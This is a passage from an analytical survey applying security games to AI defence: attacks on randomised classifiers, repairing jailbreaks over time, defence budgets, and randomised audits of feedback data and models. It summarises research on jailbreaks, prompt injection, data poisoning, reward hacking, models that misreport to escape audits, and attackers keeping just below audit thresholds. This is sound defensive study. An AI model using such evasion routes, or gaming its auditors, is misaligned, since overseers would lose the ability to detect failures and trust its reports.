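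In the experiments described so far, the attacker had full access to the defender's models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies an attacker who has to prepare the attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the deployed one. It tests nine attacks across 181 models. The defender deploys either an ordinary model or a defended one, such as one with adversarial training, and the attacker chooses which kind to use as a substitute. Attacks generally worked best when the substitute was the same kind as the deployed model.

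For one of the attacks on ImageNet, the deployed models made these percentages of errors:

| | Ordinary model deployed | Defended model deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prepared on an ordinary model | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Attack prepared on a defended model | 34.8 | 36.4 |

In equilibrium, the defender deploys the ordinary model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.1%, compared with 36.4% if the defender always uses the defended model. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for every attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The gain from mixing was at most about one percentage point, and it was zero in seven of the 18 cases. When the attacker could choose among all nine attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

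Fenaux and colleagues present this gain as the security a defender loses by being transparent. However, they assume that a transparent defender must always deploy the same kind of model. Because the game is zero-sum, a defender could publish its probabilities and lose nothing as long as it kept each draw secret. The figures therefore measure the benefit of keeping the draw secret, which is very small here.

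The defender could easily lose more than this if the draw leaked. In the ImageNet example, an attacker who always knew which kind of model it faced would raise the error rate to 41.1%. Mixing is therefore worthwhile only if the attacker learns the draw less than about 7% of the time, compared with 50% in the two-asset example. An APT inside the company's network might well find out which model is running, and if it steals the weights, it no longer needs a substitute.

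The study found another case in which researchers had tested defences with weak attacks, prepared only on ordinary models. On CIFAR-10, the strongest of these attacks raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 points for the strongest attack prepared on a defended substitute model.

### An attacker who tries again

All these results assume that the attacker has one attempt at each input. But an attacker can often submit an image to an online service many times. Suppose a randomised defence stops each attempt with probability 0.9, independently of the others, and there is no penalty for failing. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability about 0.995.

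*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A deterministic classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it always gives the same answer to the same image, so the attacker has to find a different alteration to get a different answer.

Lucas and colleagues tested this with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. They compared it with a version that used the same noise every time. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies in each vote.

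Repeated attempts also undo the benefit of mixing two classifiers. If the attacker can fool classifier A, it can keep submitting the same altered image until the defender draws A. It eventually succeeds on every input for which it can fool at least one classifier. The share of such inputs is at least as large as the risk of either classifier alone, so the defender would do no worse, and often better, with a single classifier.

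A defender can sometimes keep the benefits of a randomised defence without drawing new random numbers each time. Lucas and colleagues fixed the random numbers in three such defences and attacked them again. Two were about as robust as before, provided that smoothing used at least five noisy copies. The third, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, fell from 88% accuracy to 67%. Alternating between two fixed noise patterns raised its accuracy to 83%, and using three restored it completely.

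*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If the defender fixes enough random draws in advance and takes a majority vote over them, the resulting classifier is likely to be nearly as robust as the randomised one. The number of draws required grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has.

One advantage of fresh noise is that it can support a mathematical guarantee. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, used noise to guarantee an accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10 against any alteration up to a certain size, with over 82% accuracy on unaltered images. Lucas and colleagues note that randomised smoothing loses its guarantee if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. Such guarantees also concern the average result, so they don't protect against an attacker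 who needs only one success in many attempts.

### Detection and fixed draws

The arithmetic changes if failed attempts are risky. Suppose that after each failure the company notices the attacker and permanently blocks it with probability *d*. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*d*).

The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 10% if the company blocks them after every failure, 18% if it notices half of the failures, and 92% if it notices one in a hundred. Failed attacks on image classifiers are hard to notice because each one is an ordinary-looking image that receives the correct label. The company could look for repeated submissions of the same image, but the attacker could vary it slightly or spread the attempts over many accounts.

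A limit on attempts also helps. An attacker with five attempts succeeds 41% of the time, compared with 99.5% for 50 attempts.

The company could instead draw one classifier for each user and keep it fixed, so that submitting the same image again doesn't help. But an attacker with 50 accounts gets 50 draws and is back to a 99.5% chance of success, so this defence works only if accounts are hard to get. The attacker can also query repeatedly to work out which classifier its account has, and then design an attack for that one.

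The earlier example shows how much this matters. Both classifiers have a risk of 0.5 and *r* is 0.2. Suppose also that one alteration fools both classifiers on another 20% of inputs, and that the attacker can fool only A on 10% and only B on 10%. The risks are:

| Defence and attacker | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | 0.5 |
| Random mix, one attempt per input | 0.4 |
| Random mix, draw fixed for each user, attacker learns the draw | 0.5 |
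| Random mix, new draw each time, unlimited free attempts | 0.6 |

Mixing therefore helps most when the attacker gets only one chance, as a driver approaching a checkpoint at LAX does. Someone trying to fool a face scanner at a staffed border gate may also get only one chance, but someone trying to get past a language model's safeguards can usually reword the request and try again.

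## Safeguards on language models that are repaired over time

An attacker may reword a refused request to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model or add a filter, and the attacker then looks for another jailbreak. Because the safeguards keep changing, unlike the roads into an airport, the game between the two sides is hard to specify.

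### Why nobody can list the moves

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) restricts a conversation with a language model so that it becomes a finite game. The attacker chooses each prompt from a finite list, the model chooses each reply from another finite list that includes a refusal, and the conversation ends after a fixed number of turns. The model isn't told whether the user is malicious, and its input may be either the whole conversation or only the latest prompt.

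The game between attacker and defender is finite, so it has an equilibrium, but it is far too large to solve. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Attackers can also combine known tricks. Fifty tricks give 19,600 combinations of three, and a hundred give 161,700. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) derives an equilibrium for a simplified version of this game, in which the number of combinations gives the attacker an advantage. A defence that misleads the attacker can remove that advantage.

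Whether a prompt to a language model is an attack can depend on the earlier conversation, the documents the model has retrieved and the tools it can use. "Follow the instructions in the attached file" may be harmless with one file and dangerous with another, especially if the model can send email. Attacks on image classifiers were easier to define, because a simple rule determined which alterations counted and the right label depended only on the picture.

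The payoffs don't stay fixed either, because an update can change which attacks work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how strongly jailbreak success was correlated between pairs of models. The correlation was about 0.81 for models trained with the same recipe and 0.56 for models that differed in their safety training data. Almost all of the drop came from one collection of prompts, and the correlation was still 0.82 for a set of human-written jailbreaks. A change in the safety data can therefore make a payoff table badly out of date for some attacks while hardly affecting it for others.

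A guard also has to be in place before the attack, so it helps to keep the attacker guessing, whereas a language model replies after it has seen the prompt. *MAGIC* (2026), which sets an attacking model against a defending one, therefore uses an equilibrium in which the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt. Such a defender would be safe against any prompt without randomising, but the definition doesn't show how to find one. A company might still want to randomise which conversations it sends for a slow, expensive check, since it can't check them all.

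### Finding and fixing every attack

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, leave out the details of the conversation and ask whether a company that keeps finding and fixing attacks ever finishes. An attack is open if it still works and covered if the current defence stops it. The company tests its system in rounds, under three assumptions:

- *Persistent discovery*: in every round, the company has at least a probability *e* of finding each open attack.
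- *Effective repair*: the company fixes every attack it finds before the next round.
- *Retained protection*: later updates never undo an earlier fix.

A single attack then stays open through one round with probability at most 1 − *e*, and through *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *e*)^*t*. The chance that at least one of *N* attacks is still open can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

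*N* × (1 − *e*)^*t*.

This shrinks towards zero, so the company eventually covers everything. The rounds don't have to be independent, and the testers can change their methods, as long as their chance of finding each open attack never falls below *e*.

Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, *e* is 0.01, and the company will accept a 1% chance that an attack is still open. Because (1 − *e*)^*t* is at most exp(−*et*), it is enough to run

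ln(10,000 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 1,382 rounds.

(Without this approximation, the answer is 1,375.) At one round a day, that is nearly four years. Ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds, but halving *e* would double the total.

A value of 0.01 for *e* is demanding because it requires the company to find and fix at least 100 attacks, on average, in the first round, when all 10,000 are open. If each round instead tested one attack chosen at random, *e* would be 1/10,000, and the same calculation would give about 138,000 rounds.

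Repairs take far fewer rounds if each fix covers a whole family of attacks. If the company tests one random attack per round and each fix covers only that attack, it needs about 98,000 rounds on average to cover all 10,000, because towards the end almost every round repeats an attack it has already fixed. If the attacks fall into 100 families of equal size and each fix covers a whole family, the average is about 519 rounds.

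Majumdar and Chavan also allow for attacks that become harder to find. If the chance of finding an attack is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the company still finds it eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the company has a 50% chance of never finding it. A company that uses a good testing method less and less may therefore never find the attack.

Some discoveries come from real attacks instead of tests. The company can then prevent a repeat, but the theorem does not account for the harm already done.

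### An attack surface that keeps growing

The bound applies to a fixed, finite set of attacks, but each new model capability adds attacks to that set. For example, once models could read much longer prompts, attackers could fill a prompt with demonstrations that steered the model towards forbidden behaviour.

Majumdar and Chavan prove that the company will eventually cover each particular attack, even if new ones keep appearing forever, provided it keeps a minimum chance of finding each attack and its fixes work and last. If the set of attacks is finite, none is open after the last repair, but if new attacks keep appearing, there may never be a point after which none is open. For example, if one new attack becomes possible each month and the company always fixes it a month later, no attack lasts longer than a month, but there is always one open.

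A promise that every attack will eventually stop working is consistent with Vassilev's proof that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. Each month's defence misses some attacks, but the attacks it misses change over time. An advanced persistent threat needs only one working attack and can wait for the next one, so the promise is of limited value to its target.

### How much to spend

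Majumdar and Chavan then turn to the company's budget, using a Stackelberg game. The company first chooses *m*, the rate at which it finds and fixes a weakness before anyone exploits it, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after a compromise. A compromise then lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker sees both rates and chooses an amount of effort *a*, which finds the weakness at rate *ra*. The attacker wins the race with probability *ra*/(*ra* + *m*), so its expected payoff is

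(*v*/μ) × *ra*/(*ra* + *m*) − *ca*,

where *v* is the value of access per unit of time and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort.

The first small amount of effort earns the attacker *vr*/(*m*μ) per unit and costs *c* per unit. Further effort earns less, so the attacker stays away altogether if

*m* × μ ≥ *vr*/*c*.

Call the right-hand side θ. If the product *m*μ is below θ, the attacker goes ahead and succeeds with probability 1 − √(*m*μ/θ).

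The company wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative numbers, both rates start at 1, θ is 4, and the company loses 8 per unit of time while compromised. If it spends nothing more, it has a 50% chance of a compromise lasting 1 unit on average, for an expected loss of 4. Their formulas give five kinds of best policy, depending on the cost of raising each rate by 1:

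| Cost of raising discovery rate | Cost of raising repair rate | Best policy | Chance of compromise | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Spend nothing more | 50% | 4.00 |
| 1.5 | 8 | Improve discovery only | 33% | 3.83 |
| 3 | 2 | Improve repair only | 36% | 3.03 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Improve both, but accept some attacks | 33% | 3.03 |
| 1 | 1 | Deter the attacker | 0% | 2.00 |

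In the fourth row, the company could deter the attacker by spending 3.43, but it does better by spending 1.40 and accepting an expected loss of 1.63. With these numbers, deterrence is the best policy only if raising the discovery rate costs at most 1 or raising the repair rate costs at most 0.25.

To deter an attacker at the least cost, the company usually has to improve both rates. If raising the discovery rate costs κ per unit and raising the repair rate costs η, the cheapest combination is

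*m* = √(ηθ/κ) and μ = √(κθ/η).

If either formula gives a rate below the starting level, the company leaves that rate alone and raises only the other. In the last row of the table, the company raises both rates from 1 to 2, at a total cost of 2. To deter the attacker through discovery alone, it would have to raise *m* to 4, at a cost of 3.

This is advice about how much to spend. It involves no mixed strategy because, although each side finds the weakness at a random time, the company doesn't randomise anything.

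The company needs to know the attacker's payoffs. Suppose it has raised both rates to 2 to deter a criminal, but then faces a foreign intelligence service that values access four times as much. Then θ is 16, the chance of compromise is 50%, and the company expects to lose 2 in addition to the 2 it has spent.

Like FlipIt, the model also assumes that the attacker profits only while the exploit works. If a single success yields a stolen file worth *W*, faster repair doesn't help, and the company can deter the thief only by raising *m* to at least *rW*/*c*.

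In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. UKTN (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute got round the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours.

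In Majumdar and Chavan's model, making effort ten times as expensive cuts θ to a tenth, so these are substantial gains against attackers with small budgets, but an intelligence service can easily afford $14,000. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, companies have made models much more robust against only some misuse requests, and FAR.AI's testers can break the safeguards on others in about ten minutes.

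### Equilibria for conversations

In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model a conversation as a game between an attacker and a defender. In each round the defender accepts, rejects or redirects a prompt, and the attacker sees the response and writes another prompt. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both.

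Han and Zhu define an equilibrium that an analyst could find by working backwards from the last round, as in the chemical-plant game. They don't compute it, because an attacker could write any number of prompts. Instead, they look for a local equilibrium, in which the current prompt fails and similar prompts have a low average success rate. This condition is weak because an attacker can look for the best of the similar prompts or, as with image classifiers, keep trying.

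A defence called the Purple Agent simulates the prompts an attacker might try next, stores those that would succeed, and blocks any new prompt that closely resembles one of them or an earlier successful attack. Against the stronger of two automated attacks on DeepSeek-V3, it cut the average number of successful jailbreaks in 200 rounds from 79 to 39. In tests of 100 rounds, it cut the number from 46 to 18 on DeepSeek-V3 but only from 34 to 27 on Llama-3.1-70B. The reduction is useful, but an attacker who still succeeds 39 times in 200 rounds has plenty of reason to continue.

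The payoffs also include no penalty for refusing harmless requests, so a defender that rejected every prompt would get 0, its highest possible payoff. Han and Zhu report no test on ordinary requests, though they take the small number of blocks as a sign that the agent wouldn't interfere with ordinary use. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) addresses this problem by training the defender both to answer harmless requests helpfully and to deflect harmful ones. Its game between attacker and defender can be general-sum.

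*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines equilibria for players that are language models. Each player chooses a prompt that guides its model's reasoning, and the model then produces a message or a decision. In an example about a phishing email to a professor, Zhu assumes that the attacker's model sends a particular message with probability 94% and that the recipient clicks on the link with probability 27%, so the attack succeeds about 25% of the time. Because both probabilities are assumed, the 25% is neither a measurement nor the solution of a game.

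Zhu's *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) defines a similar equilibrium for players who choose at the same time. In its example, an attacker and a defender play rock-paper-scissors, and each has five prompts that make its model play the three moves with different probabilities. Zhu calls one pair of prompts an equilibrium, assuming that neither player can do better by switching. With the probabilities given, however, the defender could gain 0.02 per game by switching to another prompt. Each player also has a prompt that makes all three moves equally likely, so both could have played the ordinary equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

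The definition may still be useful, but someone would have to measure how real models respond to each prompt. The matching-pennies experiments described earlier suggest that models often won't follow the probabilities they are given. So far, Majumdar and Chavan have solved a game about budgets, Han and Zhu have tested a defence without solving their full game, and Zhu has defined equilibria without computing or testing them on a real system.

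### Whether companies find the attacks

Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee depends on its three assumptions. One of them, persistent discovery, fails if the company's tests can never produce a certain type of attack. Then *e* is zero for that type, and the bound gives no information no matter how many rounds the company runs.

Outsiders find attacks that a company's own testers miss, but they may not report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Better reporting would raise *e* for the attacks that researchers find, but an APT that finds a jailbreak has a strong incentive to keep it secret.

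### Whether the fixes work

Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. In an especially clear example, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports that a small add-on to a model cut the success rate of the tested jailbreaks from 100% to 0%. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that the methods generally worked less well on newer models.

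OpenAI runs a repair loop of this kind for the agent in its Atlas browser. It trains an automated attacker to find prompt injections and then, as ITPro describes, trains updated versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work. OpenAI shipped one such update after its attacker found a new class of prompt injections. Fortune (2025) reported that the company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

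A fix for known attacks may not stop new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

Old attacks can also stop working without anyone repairing anything. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an evolutionary algorithm to develop attacks on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, then tried them on the other three. Attacks succeeded between 12% and 34% of the time on the generation they were developed for, but at most 8% of the time on any other. Attacks on newer models mostly failed even on older ones, which nobody could have repaired against them. A new model can therefore resist a collection of old jailbreaks simply because they were developed for other models.

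Fixes also reach only some models. Researchers had found that GPT-4 was much easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data. When *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested later models in Hausa, a West African language, GPT-5.1 was still about 15 percentage points less safe than in English, while Claude 4.5 Opus was safer in Hausa.

### Whether protection lasts

Of the assumptions, retained protection has the most evidence against it. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran two kinds of automated attack against three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests each time. The attacks succeeded in 5.8% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 2.7% on Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

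Some of that rise may come from differences in testing. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and Fable 5 had left far more prompts unanswered. Among the prompts that each model answered, the attack that searches through many versions of a request succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. But a single persuasive rewording succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1, which is hard to explain by differences in testing alone.

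In the same release, the elaborate attack's success rate fell by almost half on requests that endangered children, a weakness that the first round of testing had identified. The results show that a company can repair one weakness while the system as a whole becomes easier to attack. They don't prove that any particular fix stopped working, because Franco generated new attack prompts for each model.

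The Gemma results follow a similar pattern. Attacks developed for each generation succeeded 21%, 19%, 34% and 12% of the time. Mitra ran the algorithm only three times per model, too few for a statistically significant difference, but in every run Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4.

Even harmless training can weaken safeguards. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after further training on harmless reasoning tasks, models often recognised that a request was harmful and then reasoned their way to helping with it. Adding a small amount of safety data restored the safeguards, but a developer has to know to include it.

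Majumdar and Chavan propose that companies check for such losses. A company would keep a growing collection of known attacks and another of harmless requests, and release an update to its input filter only if the updated filter blocked all of the attacks and none of the harmless requests. They have built a small version of this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

The check covers only the prompts in the collections, so a reworded attack could still get through. It also requires many tests if the model's replies vary. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a company would need to test it 299 times without it succeeding once. For 10,000 known attacks, that is about three million tests per update.

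A company also can't repair copies of a model that it doesn't control. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) models this situation in the case where anyone can download the weights. The developer edits the weights once to make the safeguards harder to remove, and the attacker then studies the edited model and chooses the best attack. An APT that steals a company's weights is in this attacker's position. The stolen copy keeps every weakness the model had when it was stolen, and the APT can test attacks on it without the company noticing.

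## A proposal to allocate AI audits and models by security game

AI companies check the feedback they train models on and test the models before release. They have too few reviewers to check everything, but they can keep secret what they check, much as the police at LAX did with their checkpoints. Prompts are different, because a language model has to respond to every one, and an attacker whose prompt fails can reword it and try again.

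*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct proposal so far to apply security games to this work. Milind Tambe, a co-author, also worked on ARMOR. The paper is a six-page research agenda that includes no worked numerical example, reports no trial and leaves test environments to future work.

### Three proposed games

| | Training feedback | Evaluation | Deployment |
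|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | Company training a model | Organisation auditing a model | Provider with several models |
| Attacker | Annotators who corrupt their feedback | Someone exploiting lightly checked areas, or chance failures | Users with malicious prompts, or chance failures |
| Targets | Items of feedback | Domains such as medicine, law and coding | Tasks or domains |
| Resources | Limited checks by people or weaker models | Human experts and weaker models | Limited capacity on models of differing ability and cost |
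| Random choice | Which items to check | Which domain each reviewer audits | Which model handles a task |

Kim and colleagues explicitly call for random audits of feedback and models. For deployment, they say only that the defender decides which model gets which task, so the random choice in the last column is an inference from security games.

Much of the feedback consists of preference data, in which annotators compare two answers and say which is better. According to Kim and colleagues, an attacker can shift a model's behaviour by corrupting 1% to 5% of these comparisons. Companies usually try to filter out suspicious data, but a fixed filter encourages attackers to stay just below its threshold. Kim and colleagues propose that companies instead commit to random checks, with more checks on the most influential items. They admit that the payoffs would be hard to set, because a company would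 have to estimate how much each corrupted item would harm the finished model, even though the data are noisy and change over time, and annotators may collude.

In the evaluation game, the reviewers sent to a domain would use ordinary methods, such as trying to jailbreak the model. The payoffs should reflect rare disasters as well as average errors, which are easier to measure. Human experts, weaker models and automated tests each miss different things, and Kim and colleagues know of no single framework that covers them all.

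Deployment looks the least promising of the three. Providers often don't know how risky each model is on each task, the range of tasks is open-ended, and the payoffs can shift quickly. Attackers can also resend a request until a weaker model handles it, much as they can resubmit an image to a randomised classifier.

### One reviewer for three domains

Suppose a company has one reviewer to cover medicine, law and coding. A failure that nobody audits costs 10 in medicine, 6 in law and 3 in coding, and an audited one costs nothing. The game is zero-sum. If the reviewer audits medicine with probability *m* and law the rest of the time, the attacker's gains are equal when

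10(1 − *m*) = 6*m*, which gives *m* = 0.625.

The reviewer therefore spends 62.5% of the time on medicine, 37.5% on law and none on coding, and the expected loss is 3.75. This matches the result in the simulator section because the build server, weights store and gateway had the same losses. Coding gets no time because an attacker gains only 3 there even if nobody reviews it, and any time moved to coding would raise the loss in medicine or law above 3.75. With two reviewers, coverage would be 83% for medicine, 72% for law and 44% for coding, and the expected loss would fall to 1.67.

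Leaving coding unaudited is a mistake if a failure there lets an attacker reach the other two domains. Suppose flawed code gets into the software that runs the medical and legal services, and an attacker can then cause all three losses, which total 19. The reviewer should then spend 66% of the time on coding, 34% on medicine and none on law. That would limit the expected loss to 6.6, compared with 19 under the original allocation.

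If a coding failure opens the route with probability *q*, the average loss from the failure is 3 + 16*q*, so *q* only has to be above about 5% for the loss to exceed 3.75. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks build on one another and that it is unclear how to represent this in a security game.

A company that never audits coding is also unlikely to find out that it has underestimated *q*. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem. The researchers asked language models to report which parts of an input had influenced their answers, then checked some parts by changing them and seeing whether the answer changed. If the auditor mostly checks the parts that a model reports as important, the model can escape scrutiny by reporting that nothing mattered. When the researchers stated the payoffs explicitly,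 five commercial models almost always chose the kind of report that the audit rule rewarded. They also prove that truthful reporting is better for the model than reporting nothing if every part has at least a small chance of being audited.

In the three-domain example, reserving 10% of the reviewer's time for coding would raise the expected loss from 3.75 to 4.13 if the original payoffs are right. That increase seems reasonable in exchange for a chance to discover that those payoffs are wrong.

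The calculation also assumes that an attacker chooses where to strike. Kim and colleagues also use the attacker to represent chance failures, but those don't move to wherever the reviewer is absent. Suppose 70% of failures happen in coding and 15% in each of the other domains. Without audits, coding would contribute 2.1 to the average loss per failure, medicine 1.5 and law 0.9, so the reviewer should always audit coding, the domain that the equilibrium ignores. This leaves an average loss of 2.4, against 3.2 under the equilibrium mix. The equilibrium mix is worth the extra loss only if the company fears an attacker or has little idea where failures will happen.

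### What auditing has in its favour

Randomising audits is still a more promising use of security games than randomising a model's own answers. A company can count its reviewers and their hours, but nobody can list the inputs on which a model fails. The company can also randomly select the items to check after annotators submit their work, so the selection cannot leak while the attacker is deciding what to corrupt.

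An annotator who wants to shift a model's behaviour usually has to corrupt many comparisons, and each one gives the company another chance to catch them. If the company checks 5% of comparisons at random and recognises every corrupted one it checks, an annotator who corrupts 50 escapes detection with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

This works much less well for the huge collections of web pages that developers use in the first stage of training. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about 250 poisoned examples were enough, however large the collection. A company that checked 10,000 of 100 million documents would have a 2.5% chance of finding any of the 250.

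A caught attacker can also be made to pay. *Audit Games* (2013) adds a fine to the security game, which the attacker pays only if the defender audits the target under attack. With a fine *F*, an attack on a domain worth *u* that the reviewer audits with probability *c* earns the attacker

*u*(1 − *c*) − *F* × *c*,

which is negative when *c* is more than *u*/(*u* + *F*). If *F* is 12, the company needs to audit medicine just over 45% of the time, law 33% and coding 20%. These add up to slightly less than 100%, so a single reviewer can deter attacks on all three domains. Without a fine, one reviewer cannot deter any of them.

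However, the fine deters only people it hurts. An annotator who works for a living loses income and an account, while an intelligence service may lose only a false identity. Punishment also does some harm to the defender, which *Audit Games* takes into account.

The checks must also be hard to recognise. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested this on 90 paid annotators. Some got check questions that looked like the rest of the work, and others got obvious ones that told them which option to select. The hidden questions were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones. This is evidence about carelessness, since nobody in the experiment was trying to poison a model.

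### Frequent checks or heavy fines

Prime Intellect, an AI company, used checks of this kind when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers generated by outside contributors' computers (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). A contributor could save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short, so each had to submit a cryptographic record of the computation. A trusted validator could check this record up to 100 times faster than the contributor had produced the answers. The system also assigned the problems, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones.

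Contributors earned rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the validator could save more effort by checking batches at random, because contributors who don't know which batches it will check have a reason to be honest on all of them. The run was meant to train a model, so it is better evidence that such checks are practical than that they deter cheating.

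Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1 and cheating saves 0.5. If the validator checks 5% of batches, cheating is unprofitable only if the penalty is more than 9. If it checks 20%, a penalty of just over 1.5 is enough. In theory, then, a company can check rarely if it punishes severely.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested that idea on a small language model in training. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, which imitates human judgement, and the trained model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues audited random answers with more reliable judges and fined the model for answers that the reward model had greatly overrated. They kept the audit probability times the fine rate constant, then measured how often other AI judges preferred the final model's answers to those it gave before this training:

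| Answers audited | Fine rate | Preferred to earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent, mild audits clearly worked better. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the model learns, because a few answers dominate an update when fines are rare but enormous. That explanation wouldn't apply to a human annotator, let alone an APT.

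They also tried auditing only the answers on which two reward models disagreed most. Per audit, this improved the model about as much as random audits did. There were slight signs that the model had learned to keep its answers just below the audit threshold, though the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

Targeted checks do find more errors than random ones when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) examined the 10% of comparisons on which five preference models disagreed most. The models' average verdict was wrong on 41% of these, compared with 24% of all comparisons. A company could therefore target most of its checks and choose the rest at random.

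Penalties can also weaken the motive to audit. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a model that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. Suppose the model gains 1 by giving a bad answer and loses 5 if the auditor checks it. The auditor gains 4 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for every audit, and loses another 1 if the answer was good. In the only equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of answers and 60% of answers are good. If the model's penalty doubles to 10, the auditor checks only 10%, and the share of good answers stays at 60%.

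A company can avoid this outcome by committing to check slightly more than 20% of answers, even when its audits find nothing. The model then does best by giving only good answers. This is the advantage of a Stackelberg strategy, but managers may struggle to keep paying for audits that never find a bad answer.

Agarwal and colleagues also point out that learning systems generally don't settle at the mixed equilibrium, so they adjusted the rewards during training. In a single run with a coding model, the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards. On a separate set of problems, the model again gave fewer wrong answers, but it declined so many problems that it solved fewer than a model trained with a simple fixed reward.

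None of these experiments tests the allocation that Kim and colleagues propose, with reviewers spread at random over domains of different value.

### Reviewers who miss what they inspect

The three-domain example assumed that the reviewer catches every failure in the domain under audit. If the reviewer catches only a share *d*, an attack on a domain worth *u* costs *u*(1 − *d* × *c*) on average. Equalising the losses in medicine and law now gives:

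| Share of failures caught | Time on medicine | Time on law | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 3.75 |
| 80% | 69% | 31% | 4.50 |
| 60% | 79% | 21% | 5.25 |
| 40% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 |

As detection gets worse, the reviewer should spend more time on the most valuable domain. If detection falls to 40% or below, the reviewer should stay there permanently instead of randomising.

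A reviewer may need to spend more time on the domain they are worse at. One who catches every failure in law but only half of those in medicine should spend 91% of the time on medicine, because medicine needs more audits to bring its expected loss down to the level of law. The expected loss is then 5.5, compared with 6.9 if the company keeps to the original 62.5%. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), some auditors cannot inspect certain targets at all, for example because they lack the expertise, so giving them more time would not protect those targets.

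Automated auditors miss failures too. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a language model that audited records of AI agents' actions caught 81.5% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. A selective version, which used simple rules to decide when to call the auditor, caught 72.8% and wrongly flagged 5.9%, using less than a third as many tokens. A company with enough tokens to run the full audit on 30% of its records would catch about 24% of the unsafe ones. With the same number of tokens, it could run the selective audit on 98% of its records and catch about 71% of the unsafe ones. An attacker who had studied either auditor could presumably reduce the share it catches.

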